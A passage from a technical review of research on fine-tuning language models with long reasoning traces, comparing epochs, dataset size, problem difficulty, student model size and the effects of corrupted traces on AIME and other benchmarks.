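Training Olmo3-7B for 128 epochs on 400 examples beat training it for one epoch on 51,200 examples by an average of 21 points, with gains of 12 to 26 points on individual tests. These differences are much larger than the usual error on AIME, and they appear in all three models.

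The models trained on small sets were overfitting by the usual measures, since their loss on the training solutions fell almost to zero while their loss on held-out solutions rose. But their benchmark scores improved, and they kept more of their general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Olmo3-7B's score fell less when it was trained repeatedly on 200 examples than when it was trained on new examples for the same number of updates.

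Kopiczko and colleagues propose using training token accuracy to decide when to stop adding epochs, because scores level off once a model has nearly memorised its training set. Token accuracy depends mainly on the number of epochs and hardly at all on the size of the set. After 16 epochs it was close to 100%, whether Olmo3-7B had trained on 200 examples or 3,200. A developer can monitor it during training without running a benchmark. But training until it reaches 100% would be too long for two of the three models. Qwen3-8B scored best when its token accuracy was 97.7%, and Qwen3-4B when it was 96.1%. By 99.9%, Qwen3-4B's score had fallen 3.4 points.

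### A large set trained for many epochs

No run in the study exceeded 51,200 updates, which is one epoch on the largest set. Sixteen epochs on that set would have taken 819,200 updates. The results support repeating a small set when the training budget is fixed, but the study did not test whether a large set would do better if trained for as many epochs as the small one.

A second experiment in the same paper gives a partial answer. Two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, each wrote solutions to the same collection of mathematics problems, and the team trained Olmo3-7B on those solutions. Its results can be rearranged to hold the number of epochs fixed while the set becomes four times as large:

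| Epochs | Growth in examples | Score with 8B teacher | Score with 0.6B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,400 to 25,600 | 10.6% to 13.3% | 2.2% to 3.8% |
| 4 | 1,600 to 6,400 | 22.1% to 24.1% | 6.9% to 6.5% |
| 8 | 800 to 3,200 | 25.4% to 33.3% | 11.4% to 10.4% |
| 16 | 400 to 1,600 | 26.1% to 35.5% | 20.6% to 20.8% |

With the stronger teacher, larger training sets helped at every number of epochs. The gain was 2.7 points with one epoch and 9.4 points with 16. With the weaker teacher, additional examples made almost no difference. The paper's title is therefore somewhat misleading, since repetition makes additional examples more useful when the solutions are good.

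Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the same with a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and long traces by Qwen3-32B for about 20,000 mathematics problems. They compared three runs of 640 updates each:

| Examples | Epochs | Batch size | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 92.9% | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 94.9% | 61.7% | 59.9% |
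| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 95.1% | 66.0% | 63.3% |

Eight epochs on the small set beat one epoch on the large set by 13.7 points on AIME 2024, which confirms the advantage of repetition. Eight epochs on the large set scored another 4.3 points higher. That run used batches eight times as large, which kept the number of updates the same but required about eight times as much computing. Whether the 4.3-point gain on AIME justifies the extra computing depends on the budget, and scores on MATH500 barely improved.

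On a much larger scale, Liu and colleagues trained the student on each of their seven sets until its score stopped rising, which took five to six epochs on the two largest. The larger sets still gave better results, so the benefit of collecting more traces is not explained by training too briefly on the smaller sets.

Training for many epochs on a large set can eventually lower scores. Ren and colleagues doubled the training on their 20,000 examples to 16 epochs, and scores held steady or kept improving as long as the learning rate declined over the run. With a constant learning rate, some scores outside mathematics fell late in training. When the constant rate was twice as high, mathematics scores fell too.

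With short solutions, Yuan and colleagues had found that more data worked better than more repetition. LLaMA 7B scored about seven points higher after three epochs on all of GSM8K than after six epochs on half of it. With long traces, Olmo3-7B gained about nine points when Kopiczko and colleagues halved the set and doubled the epochs from four to eight. Ren and colleagues consider long traces harder to fit than short solutions, which would explain why models need more passes over them. But the starting models also differed greatly, so solution length may not be the only reason.

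### Why repetition might help

Kopiczko and colleagues present the reason repetition works as an open problem. Their most useful clue is that models trained for one epoch often fail to finish their answers. Olmo3-7B reached the end of its solution in 24% of attempts after one epoch on 51,200 examples, but in about 89% after 32 epochs on a smaller set. An unfinished attempt usually contains no final answer, so it counts as wrong.

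The paper's appendix separates finished from unfinished attempts on GPQA, in an evaluation whose scores are a little higher than those in the main results:

| Epochs | Examples | Attempts finished | Correct, of all attempts | Correct, of finished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Repetition helped the model finish more of its attempts and may also have improved its reasoning. If the model trained for one epoch had finished 98.6% of its attempts and been right in 43.0% of those, it would have scored 42%, slightly more than the model trained for 16 epochs. That would suggest the whole gain came from finishing, but 42% is probably too high, because the attempts the one-epoch model finished are likely to be on easier questions. The 16-epoch model also finished harder ones, and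 its accuracy on finished attempts was only slightly lower. Budget forcing, which makes a model answer after a set number of tokens, could help separate the effect on finishing from any effect on reasoning.

Ren and colleagues saw a related pattern within single training runs. Early on, the student's solutions became very long and its scores on many tests fell, sometimes below those of the base model. Later, the solutions grew shorter and the scores recovered. A developer who stops after one epoch may therefore stop while the student is still in the early phase. This pattern doesn't explain why a model is still in that phase after 51,200 updates on new examples but has left it after the same number of updates on repeated ones.

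Liu and colleagues also observed that some overfitting improved their scores, and they suggest that exposure bias explains this. During SFT, the model always predicts the next token of a teacher's text, but in a test it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Over thousands of tokens, small departures from the training material can add up. A model that has memorised its examples is more confident at each step, so it may drift less. Kopiczko and colleagues found that confidence rose with the number of epochs, but neither team tested whether the higher confidence caused the better scores.

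### What changed between NuminaMath and LIMO

When Ye and colleagues compared LIMO with 100,000 NuminaMath examples, they changed the type of solution, its source and the difficulty of the problems along with the number of examples.

To separate the effect of solution type from that of dataset size, Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base for eight epochs on the same 20,000 problems with three kinds of solution. The first run used NuminaMath's own solutions, which are mostly short and uneven in quality. The second used full traces from Qwen3-32B, including the reasoning before the final write-up. The third used only the write-up from those traces, which sets out the solution step by step without the earlier exploration.

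| Training solutions | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 14.7% | 44.1% |
| NuminaMath's own | 74.8% | 14.0% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, write-up only | 82.4% | 17.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, full trace | 95.1% | 66.0% | 63.3% |

Replacing NuminaMath's solutions with full traces while keeping the same problems raised the AIME 2024 score by 52 points. LIMO led the NuminaMath model by 51 points in the first version of its paper (57.1% against 6.5%) and by 57 points in the published version (63.3% against 6.5%). The starting models differ, so these figures cannot be subtracted directly, but the type of solution alone could account for all or nearly all of LIMO's lead. That lead is therefore very weak evidence that 800 examples are better than 100,000.

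Most of the 52 points came from the exploratory part of the trace. Better-written short solutions from a strong teacher added only 3 points on AIME 2024, although they helped more on the other two tests. However, the experiment did not control for the amount of text. A full trace can run to 16,384 tokens, many times the length of a short solution, so the student trained on full traces also saw far more text.

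In LIMO's comparison with OpenThoughts-114k, both datasets contain long traces, but the number of epochs may also matter. If the OpenThoughts model trained for only a few epochs and the LIMO model for 15, repetition could explain part of LIMO's advantage.

### What s1's larger pool added

The comparison between s1's thousand examples and the pool of 59,000 avoids most of these problems, and a lack of training cannot explain why the two models scored about the same. Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 for five epochs with a batch size of 16, or 315 updates, and used about 56 times as much compute to train on the full pool. Since the pool has 59 times as many examples, they probably trained on it for about five epochs too, which would mean more than 18,000 updates at the same batch size. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a larger set always meant fewer epochs.

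But the additional 58,000 examples differed in kind from the selected thousand. The team's own filters rejected more than half of the pool: about 7,400 examples had technical or formatting faults, and another 27,100 were too easy because at least one of two Qwen models could already solve them. Neither model could solve the remaining 24,500. The traces in the pool were also shorter, averaging 3,600 tokens of reasoning, while the selected thousand averaged about 4,700 tokens in all.

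The near-tie therefore suggests, within the limits of a 30-problem AIME test, that adding many mostly easier examples to a thousand hard ones helped little. Training on all 24,500 hard examples in the pool, which this comparison did not do, would have tested quantity better because it would have kept the standard of difficulty fixed.

### Harder problems at a fixed set size

Choosing harder problems can raise scores without adding examples. In LIMO's test with 500 problems per set, the choice of problems changed AIME 2024 scores by 16 points. OpenThoughts gained several points by selecting harder questions for sets of 31,600.

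These experiments fix the number of examples but not the amount of text. Ye and colleagues report that correct solutions grew longer from their easiest set to their hardest, and OpenThoughts selected mathematics questions by the length of a model's answers. A student trained on the harder set therefore also trained on more tokens. Applying Liu and colleagues' method of matching solution lengths across sets to easy and hard problems could separate the effect of difficulty from that of length. Even then, the match would be somewhat artificial, because part of what makes a problem hard is that it takes a long time to solve.

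A result from 2026 suggests that difficulty may even outweigh correctness. Kopiczko and colleagues divided the traces by their 8-billion-parameter teacher into those that reached the right answer and those that did not, and trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on 400 of each:

| Training traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 37.3% | 34.2% | 23.4% |
| Wrong answers | 40.0% | 33.3% | 29.3% |

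The AIME differences are too small to mean anything, but on GPQA the student scored 5.9 points higher when trained on wrong answers. The team suggests that the wrong answers come from harder problems and that practice on them makes up for the errors. This is plausible, but they did not measure the difficulty of the two sets, so the wrong traces may have differed in some other way, such as length.

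### A theory of when to discard examples

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, try to explain when training on a selected subset should work better than training on the full set. They analyse a linear classifier, a model that separates points into two classes with a flat boundary. It is far simpler than a language model, but when the numbers of examples and dimensions are both large, its error can be calculated exactly.

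In their model, a generator labels the training points, and its boundary may be tilted away from the true one. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two boundaries, the generator's error rate is

error = arccos(ρ) / π

A generator with ρ = 1 makes no errors, while one with ρ = 0.9 mislabels about 14% of points. A separate pruner selects which points to keep. Points close to the pruner's own boundary count as hard, and distant ones count as easy.

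Suppose data are plentiful and an excellent pruner must keep a fixed share of the points. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that it should keep the hardest points if the generator is also excellent, and the easiest if the generator is poor. Intuitively, correctly labelled points near the decision boundary locate it most precisely, but a poor generator is also most likely to mislabel them.

To find out whether discarding data helps at all, the team calculated the error for small and large amounts of data, with strong and weak generators, and checked the results by simulation. Training on all the data was best in three of the four combinations. Training on a small set of hard examples was best only when data were abundant and the generator was strong.

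They also tested the theory on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. They had one image model label the pictures and choose which to keep for training another. Keeping easy examples worked better when the first model had learned from only 160,000 pictures, while keeping hard ones worked better when it had learned from all 1.2 million. They held the total number of updates constant, so smaller sets got more epochs, as in the repetition study. This complicates comparisons with the full set, but not comparisons between easy and hard sets of the same size.

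Dohmatob and colleagues then apply the theory to LIMO and s1, treating the student's starting model as the generator. They argue that this model is strong on most AIME problems, so a small, hard set should suffice, but weak on the hardest ones, where more data should keep helping. The evidence for this explanation is thin, although it is an appealing way to reconcile the two sides. They list s1 at 56.7% with a thousand examples and 53.3% with 59,000, which suggests that the small set did better, but the higher figure includes budget forcing that made the model reason for longer. Under the settings used for the full pool, the model trained on a thousand examples scored 50.0%, solving one problem fewer than the model trained on all 59,000.

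The analogy is also loose. In LIMO and s1, separate teacher models wrote the traces, so the quality of the "labels" depends on those teachers, not the student. Under the theory, hard examples with many wrong labels should be a poor choice, yet the s1 model improved greatly even though nearly half of its training solutions may be wrong. A long trace with a wrong answer can still contain many sound steps, whereas a point in the classifier's training set has a single label that is right or wrong.

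## How the answer depends on the starting model and the difficulty of the problems

In Dohmatob and colleagues' theory, the value of a small training set depends on how well the starting model can already solve the problems. Experiments with language models support this part of the theory, although the analogy between a language model and the theory's linear classifier is loose. Fine-tuning on a thousand long traces gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model for LIMO and s1, most of the improvement it needed to solve AIME problems of medium difficulty. The gains were much lower for smaller models and on the hardest problems.

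### What Qwen2.5 had already trained on

Alibaba's Qwen Team reports in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) that it pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, up from 7 trillion for the previous generation, including the data behind Alibaba's specialised mathematics models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* that this mathematics data contains over a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, exam questions and synthetic problems.

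The Qwen Team then fine-tuned the model for two epochs on more than a million examples, trained it on about 150,000 pairs of good and bad answers, and then applied reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning examples included worked solutions from the Qwen2.5-Math project. The project's full set has 2.5 million solutions to about 1.1 million problems, so the general model presumably received only part of it. Yang and colleagues made the solutions by rejection sampling and took problems from sources including the training sets of GSM8K, MATH and NuminaMath. NuminaMath also supplied more than half of the pool for s1, so the starting model may already have trained on short solutions to some of the same problems.

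The Qwen Team's own scores show how much each stage contributed:

| Model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B, base | 36.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 57.7% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 83.1% | 95.9% |

On MATH, the newer pretraining added 22 points and post-training added another 25. The base models answered with four worked examples in the prompt, so part of the 25-point gain may come from the change in test format. Even so, post-training seems to have mattered about as much as pretraining, which is the only stage mentioned in the knowledge condition of the LIMO hypothesis.

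The first LIMO model had already trained on more than a million other examples, many of them step-by-step mathematics, before it trained on the 817 long traces. Yang and colleagues limited their training sequences to 4,096 tokens, so few of their solutions can have resembled a long trace that tries several approaches. So the 817 examples were enough to move a model that was already good at short solutions to long ones. A model fresh from pretraining might need more, which would fit Vergara-Browne and colleagues' finding that post-training shortens the program a model needs.

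### Base models and models outside the Qwen family

Some base models also learn quickly from long traces. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Base on their 20,000 mathematics traces, and it scored 33.7% on AIME 2024 after 160 updates and 45.7% after 320. Kopiczko and colleagues' Olmo3-7B, a base model from another family, reached a similar level after 16 epochs on 400 traces. A model can therefore gain from a small set without first going through a million-example SFT stage, at least if it is a recent model and trains on the set many times.

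The evidence from Meta's Llama models is less favourable to small training sets. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 37.0% on AIME 2024 in Guha and colleagues' tests, but only after training on 100,000 traces. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) fine-tuned the same model on the LIMO examples, but it studied the effect of shortening the traces, not how many the model needs. A study of student model size gives the broadest comparison of the two families.

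### Which students gain from long traces

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned models on the training problems of MATH, of which there are 7,500. One copy of each model learned from long traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, and another from short solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The team kept only problems that both teachers had solved. The scores are averages over GSM8K, MATH, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench, with the differences calculated before rounding:

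| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2% | 54.3% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | +13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8% | 19.5% | −3.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5% | 33.1% | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2% | 31.5% | +3.7 |
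| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2% | 54.3% | +3.8 |

Several of these differences are too small to trust individually. Two AIME problems account for 1.3 of the 3.1 points that separate the two copies of Qwen2.5 3B. But the overall pattern is unlikely to be chance, because all five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions and all five larger ones did better with long traces.

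The 70-billion-parameter Llama benefited much less from long traces than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, so size is not the only thing that matters. Both teachers were Qwen models, which may have made their solutions easier for Qwen students to imitate. Another possible reason, suggested in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), is that Qwen models already check their work, backtrack and set subgoals before any such fine-tuning, while Llama models do not.

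Prior training in mathematics also helped small students. Li and colleagues found that long traces disadvantaged the specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B much less than the general model of the same size. Long traces also disadvantaged small base models more than their instruction-tuned versions. Both results support the knowledge condition, where knowledge again includes what a model learned in post-training.

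The smallest students also learned better from a smaller teacher. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 3.5 points lower when trained on short solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher than on solutions from a 3-billion-parameter teacher. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 6.6 points higher with the larger teacher.

For small student models, Li and colleagues recommend mixing one long trace with every four short solutions. This mixture brought Qwen2.5 3B to 45.9%, better than either kind alone, and Llama 3.2 3B to 35.1%. They chose the ratio by comparing Qwen2.5 3B's scores on the same five tests, so the mixture's advantage for that model is probably somewhat inflated. Answers averaged about 1,250 tokens after training on the mixture, compared with 580 after training on short solutions and 3,380 after training on long traces. In one example, the student trained on long traces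 repeated the same reasoning and never stopped.

### Too little training or too little capacity

A student model that fails to end its answers may need more training. Li and colleagues trained for two epochs, and Kopiczko and colleagues found that a base model trained for few epochs often leaves its answers unfinished. *Through the Valley* (2025) found that after training on 8,000 long traces, scores fell, even in models of moderate size, and answers became much longer. Google's Gemma3-1B-it dropped to about a quarter of its original accuracy. With more traces, all the models recovered and their answers grew shorter, but the larger models recovered faster and more fully. After 32,000 traces, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct reached 66% and the 7-billion-parameter version reached 53%.

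Part of the small students' difficulty is therefore temporary. But more passes over a small dataset do not seem to remove it. LIMO's 3-billion-parameter student scored only 2.5% on AIME 2024, presumably after the same 15 epochs as the larger students. Guha and colleagues showed that a 7-billion-parameter student trained on a million traces can do very well on contest problems, but their results do not cover the sizes at which Li and colleagues found the disadvantage.

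Research in 2026 mostly confirms that long traces work poorly for small students. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) treats this as an established finding in its review of earlier work. In *MI-Distillation*, Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that long traces often give small students limited gains, sometimes smaller than those from short solutions. They also measured the gradients, which determine how training examples change a model's parameters. Long traces produced larger gradients than short solutions did, and these gradients pointed in more similar directions, especially in larger students. The same thousand traces may therefore change a larger student's parameters more strongly and consistently, which would help explain why it needs fewer of them.

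The pattern may not extend beyond mathematics. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared students trained on short solutions with students trained on QwQ's long traces, using BBH, a collection of language and logic puzzles. Over 12 kinds of puzzle, the 0.5-billion-parameter student averaged 42.9% with short solutions and 44.4% with long traces. The 7-billion-parameter student averaged 78.8% and 78.1%, respectively. If anything, the smaller student did better with long traces, though the differences are small.

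### Four tiers of contest problems

Sun and colleagues asked which problems a small set helps a model solve. They sorted the 30 problems of AIME 2024 into four tiers according to the performance of existing models:

- Easy: 4 problems that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved in more than half of its attempts without further training.
- Medium: 10 problems that models fine-tuned on small sets, such as s1.1 and LIMO, solved in more than half of their attempts.
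- Hard: 12 problems in none of the other tiers.
- Extremely Hard: 4 problems that every model solved in less than 10% of attempts.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for five epochs on growing numbers of DeepSeek-R1 traces with correct answers, and gave each model at least eight attempts per problem:

| Examples | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely Hard | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.9% | 13.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 14.6% |
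| 100 | 40.6% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| 200 | 78.1% | 58.8% | 3.1% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 500 | 96.9% | 82.5% | 11.5% | 0% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 28.4% | 0.8% | 55.7% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 92.5% | 38.5% | 0% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 91.3% | 47.9% | 0% | 62.9% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 97.5% | 52.1% | 0% | 66.7% |
| 20,000 | 96.9% | 93.8% | 49.0% | 0% | 63.8% |

Training on 100 traces made the model worse, as one would expect from *Through the Valley*. With 500 to 1,000 traces, the model solved Medium problems in about 90% of attempts, and more traces made little difference on those problems. The subject of the training problems hardly mattered, since 1,000 traces on algebra, geometry or any of five other topics brought the Medium score to about 90%. Training on short traces or on traces by Gemini led to lower Medium scores.

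The definition of the tiers is partly circular, because Sun and colleagues defined Medium problems as those that models trained on small sets can usually solve. Unsurprisingly, another small set is enough to solve them. The useful results are the number of examples at which the jump occurs and what happens on the Hard problems. They report the same general pattern for AIME 2025 in an appendix, where the original model could reliably solve only one problem and the team dropped the Easy tier.

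On Hard problems, the score rose by about 11 points per doubling from 500 to 5,000 examples. Sun and colleagues describe the trend as logarithmic, with a plateau at about 65%. Their own runs level off at about 50%. The 65% figure comes from OpenThinker2-32B, which scored 64.6% after training on a million traces from other question sources. OpenThinker-32B scored 47.9% with 114,000 traces, and DeepSeek's distilled model scored 50.0% with 800,000. One Hard problem is worth 8.3 points, so the scores are too coarse to locate a ceiling precisely. They do suggest that this model gets most of the gain available from SFT on such problems from several thousand traces, and that changing the data may then matter more than adding to it.

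### Why Hard problems take more examples

A Hard problem usually requires a series of steps, and one failure can spoil the answer. If the steps are independent and step i succeeds with probability sᵢ, the chance of solving the whole problem is

P(solved) = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_n

If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it solves the problem 59% of the time. Raising the accuracy of each step to 98% raises the solve rate to 90%. More examples could therefore keep improving the score for some time just by making each step more reliable.

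Sun and colleagues tested this by dividing a geometry problem into four questions. LIMO answered each of the first three correctly in at least seven of eight attempts, but the last in only two. Multiplying the four success rates gives 19%, and LIMO solved the whole problem in one of eight attempts, or 12.5%. QwQ-32B answered the last question correctly in seven of eight attempts and solved the whole problem in six. LIMO's failures on this problem came mainly from one difficult step rather than small errors throughout the solution.

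The models trained on small sets could often solve Hard problems in some of their attempts. After training on a thousand geometry traces, the student solved 27 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, as many as DeepSeek-R1. But the student had 32 attempts per problem and DeepSeek-R1 had only eight, so this does not show that the two have equal ability.

No amount of SFT in these experiments helped with the Extremely Hard problems. An obvious reason is that the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, solved them in only 9.4% of its attempts. One of these problems is to find the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that its blue corners land where red ones had been. DeepSeek-R1 kept using a method that required too much calculation. General advice to find an easier method did not help, but it succeeded when the researchers told it to split the problem by the arrangement of blue corners.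 This limit applies to students of DeepSeek-R1, not to language models in general, since GPT-5 later solved 95% of AIME 2025.

Fine-tuning on small sets also helped little on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. On those with free-form answers, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 5.6% as released. The models fine-tuned on small sets, s1.1 and LIMO, scored 5.2% and 7.6%, and OpenThinker-32B, which was fine-tuned on a larger set, scored 9.6%.

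### Selected and random small sets

Sun and colleagues also question whether careful selection matters. In one test, they used a language model's measure of similarity to select the thousand training problems closest to the Hard test problems. They acknowledge that this gave the selected set an unfair advantage, yet the model trained on it scored only 33.6% on the Hard tier, compared with 28.4% for a random thousand. Doubling the random set helped more, raising the score to 38.5%.

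A second test used training problems similar to both the Medium and the Hard tiers. The overall score was 56.0%, against 55.7% for the random set. Training on a thousand deliberately dissimilar problems gave 49.6%, so the choice of problems had some effect.

Sun and colleagues also tested models from the LIMO and s1 teams, who did not choose their examples by similarity to the test. LIMO scored 53.8% and s1.1 scored 56.3%, about the same as the model trained on the random set. This is good evidence that elaborate selection adds little when the pool is already good, since all the traces in the pool came from DeepSeek-R1 and had correct answers. However, the labels in the paper's tables indicate that the "random" thousand had the longest traces, which is close to one of s1's criteria. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on a truly random thousand from their weaker pool, it scored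 13 points lower on AIME 2024 than the model trained on their selected set.

### Reasoning depth and training effort

Contest problems differ in many ways at once, so they cannot show how training effort depends on the number of reasoning steps. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial logic problems to avoid this. Each problem lists facts and rules about invented properties, and the model has to pick which of four statements follows from them. The depth D is the number of levels in the proof. The simplest logic has only "if-then" rules, and four richer ones add "and", "not", "or" and "for all" in turn.

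The experiments used reinforcement learning, so they bear on SFT only by analogy. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B until it solved 90% of new problems and counted the training steps T. In every logic, the count followed a power law:

T = a D^γ

The exponent γ rose from 1.05 with "if-then" rules alone to 2.60 with all the operators, so doubling the proof depth roughly doubled the training needed in the simplest logic and multiplied it by six in the richest. The kind of proof step mattered as much as the number. Proofs of depth 8 in the richest logic took 98 training steps, more than the 80 needed for proofs of depth 96 in the simplest. The exponents were slightly lower for the 8-billion-parameter version, and a partial test on a Mistral model gave the same ordering.

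If SFT behaves similarly, the number of examples a model needs should depend on how complex the task is, contrary to the bolder claim by Ye and colleagues. Sun and colleagues' results already suggest this. In the logic study, training only on the deepest problems was the least efficient method, and starting with shallow ones was the most efficient. That result probably does not carry over to SFT, because in reinforcement learning a model gets no useful signal from a problem it never solves, whereas in SFT the teacher supplies a solution however hard the problem is.

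The study tested SFT directly only at depth 8 in the richest logic, so it gives no exponent for SFT. After two epochs on 100,000 correct proofs, the model scored 97.3% on new logic problems, compared with 90.3% after reinforcement learning. But its average on eight mathematics and science tests fell from 49.4% to 24.1%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 55.7%. The proofs were short, and after SFT the model's correct answers contained about seven statements each, compared with about 50 after reinforcement learning. A large training set can therefore teach a task almost perfectly and still damage reasoning on other tasks.

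### Do better models gain less or more?

Yuan and colleagues found that better models gained less from each doubling of GSM8K data, while Raghavendra and colleagues found that larger models gained more. Their choice of formula and test settings explains part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues also found that larger students gained more, in their case from long traces, but they studied a different question. They changed the kind of solution and kept the same problems, whereas Yuan and colleagues added more solutions of one kind.

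The two findings may both hold because the examples added different amounts to the models' earlier training. LLaMA-2 70B could already solve more than half of GSM8K before fine-tuning, so it probably had little to learn from short solutions to school problems. Long traces were new to most of the student models that Li and colleagues tested, and the larger models had the advantage because they could imitate the traces successfully.

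The measured benefit of more data also depends on the difficulty of the test problems. In Sun and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gains nothing on Medium problems after a thousand examples but makes large gains on Hard problems up to 5,000. Many of the Medium problems would be hard for a weaker model.

The answer also depends on whether one measures the gain from the first thousand examples or from later ones. A thousand traces brought the 32-billion-parameter model to 55.7% on AIME 2024, while Guha and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model needed 100,000 to reach 54.3%. From there, the smaller model gained 15 points with 12 times as many examples, and the larger one gained 8 points with 20 times as many. The larger model gained more at first but less later. The two teams used different teachers, questions and test settings, so the hundredfold difference in examples is only a rough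 guide to how much more data the smaller model needs.

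## Whether the examples teach a format or an ability

Fine-tuning on a thousand long traces raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME 2024 from about 15% to 56%, but the scores alone don't show what the model learned. For short solutions, Raghavendra and colleagues found that format errors fell early and reasoning errors kept falling. Long traces contain much more for a model to learn, so researchers have tried to isolate what it learns by damaging the traces, giving the starting model many more attempts, and changing the subject of the training problems.

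### Three things a long trace could teach

A long trace could teach any of these things, and each leads to different predictions:

- **Writing at length.** The student learns to keep going, which gives it more room for computation. If that were all, traces with their steps in random order would work about as well as intact ones.
- **Strategies**, such as checking a result, abandoning an approach or splitting a problem into parts. Wrong numbers in the traces should then do little harm, and the benefit should carry over to other subjects.
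- **New mathematics**, such as a theorem or technique the student did not know. Correct content should then matter a great deal, and the student should begin to solve problems it had failed in hundreds of attempts.

Writing at length is close to what *LIMA* meant by a format, and knowing new mathematics is clearly an ability. Strategies such as checking one's work are harder to classify, because a model may be able to use them but rarely do so. Fine-tuning teaches a strategy if the starting model never uses it successfully, and elicits it if the model sometimes does.

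### Traces with wrong numbers or shuffled steps

The developers of Sky-T1 ran the most direct test of what matters in a trace. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, took 4,618 correct mathematics traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in various ways, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who compared students of different sizes.)

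Some versions changed the content of the steps by replacing digits at random, removing checking phrases such as "wait", or using the same number of traces that ended in a wrong answer. To change the structure instead, the team had a Llama model divide each trace into steps wherever it contained a check, a backtrack or a change of direction. They then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other traces, and left the final write-up intact.

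| Training traces | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model as released) | 84.8% | 47.6% | 16.7% | 54.2% |
| Correct and intact | 89.2% | 58.5% | 40.0% | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 88.6% | 56.1% | 30.0% | 63.1% |
| All checking phrases removed | 86.6% | 54.4% | 33.3% | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits random | 85.6% | 54.8% | 30.0% | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 5.4% | 2.8% | 0% | 2.7% |
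| All steps shuffled | 81.8% | 49.1% | 23.3% | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 79.2% | 45.4% | 13.3% | 49.5% |
| All steps from other traces | 77.0% | 41.1% | 10.0% | 44.5% |

The fourth test is AMC 2023. The paper gives the released model's average as 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%.

AIME and AMC make up half of each average but have only 70 problems between them, so the average has a standard error of nearly three points, and the 3.2-point drop from training on wrong answers could be chance. On the two larger tests, MATH500 and OlympiadBench, which are more reliable, training on wrong answers lowered scores by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Shuffling all the steps lowered them by 7.4 and 9.4 points, which removed nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning.

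This makes s1's success less surprising. Claude graded only 53.6% of s1's training solutions as correct, and the new experiment shows that a training set with no correct final answers can be almost as good as a fully correct one.

The experiment also rules out answer length as the main source of the improvement. The student trained on shuffled traces wrote longer answers than the one trained on intact traces, but its accuracy was much lower. More than 92% of its answers opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was any reasoning to reconsider. The student trained on intact traces adapted the length of its answers to the problem, averaging about 4,000 tokens on MATH500 and 16,000 on AIME 2024. Before fine-tuning, it had used fewer than 900 on either.

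Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps hardly does. The result with random digits is weaker support for this than it looks. If a share c of the digits is random, the original digit appears in its place with probability

1 − c + c/10

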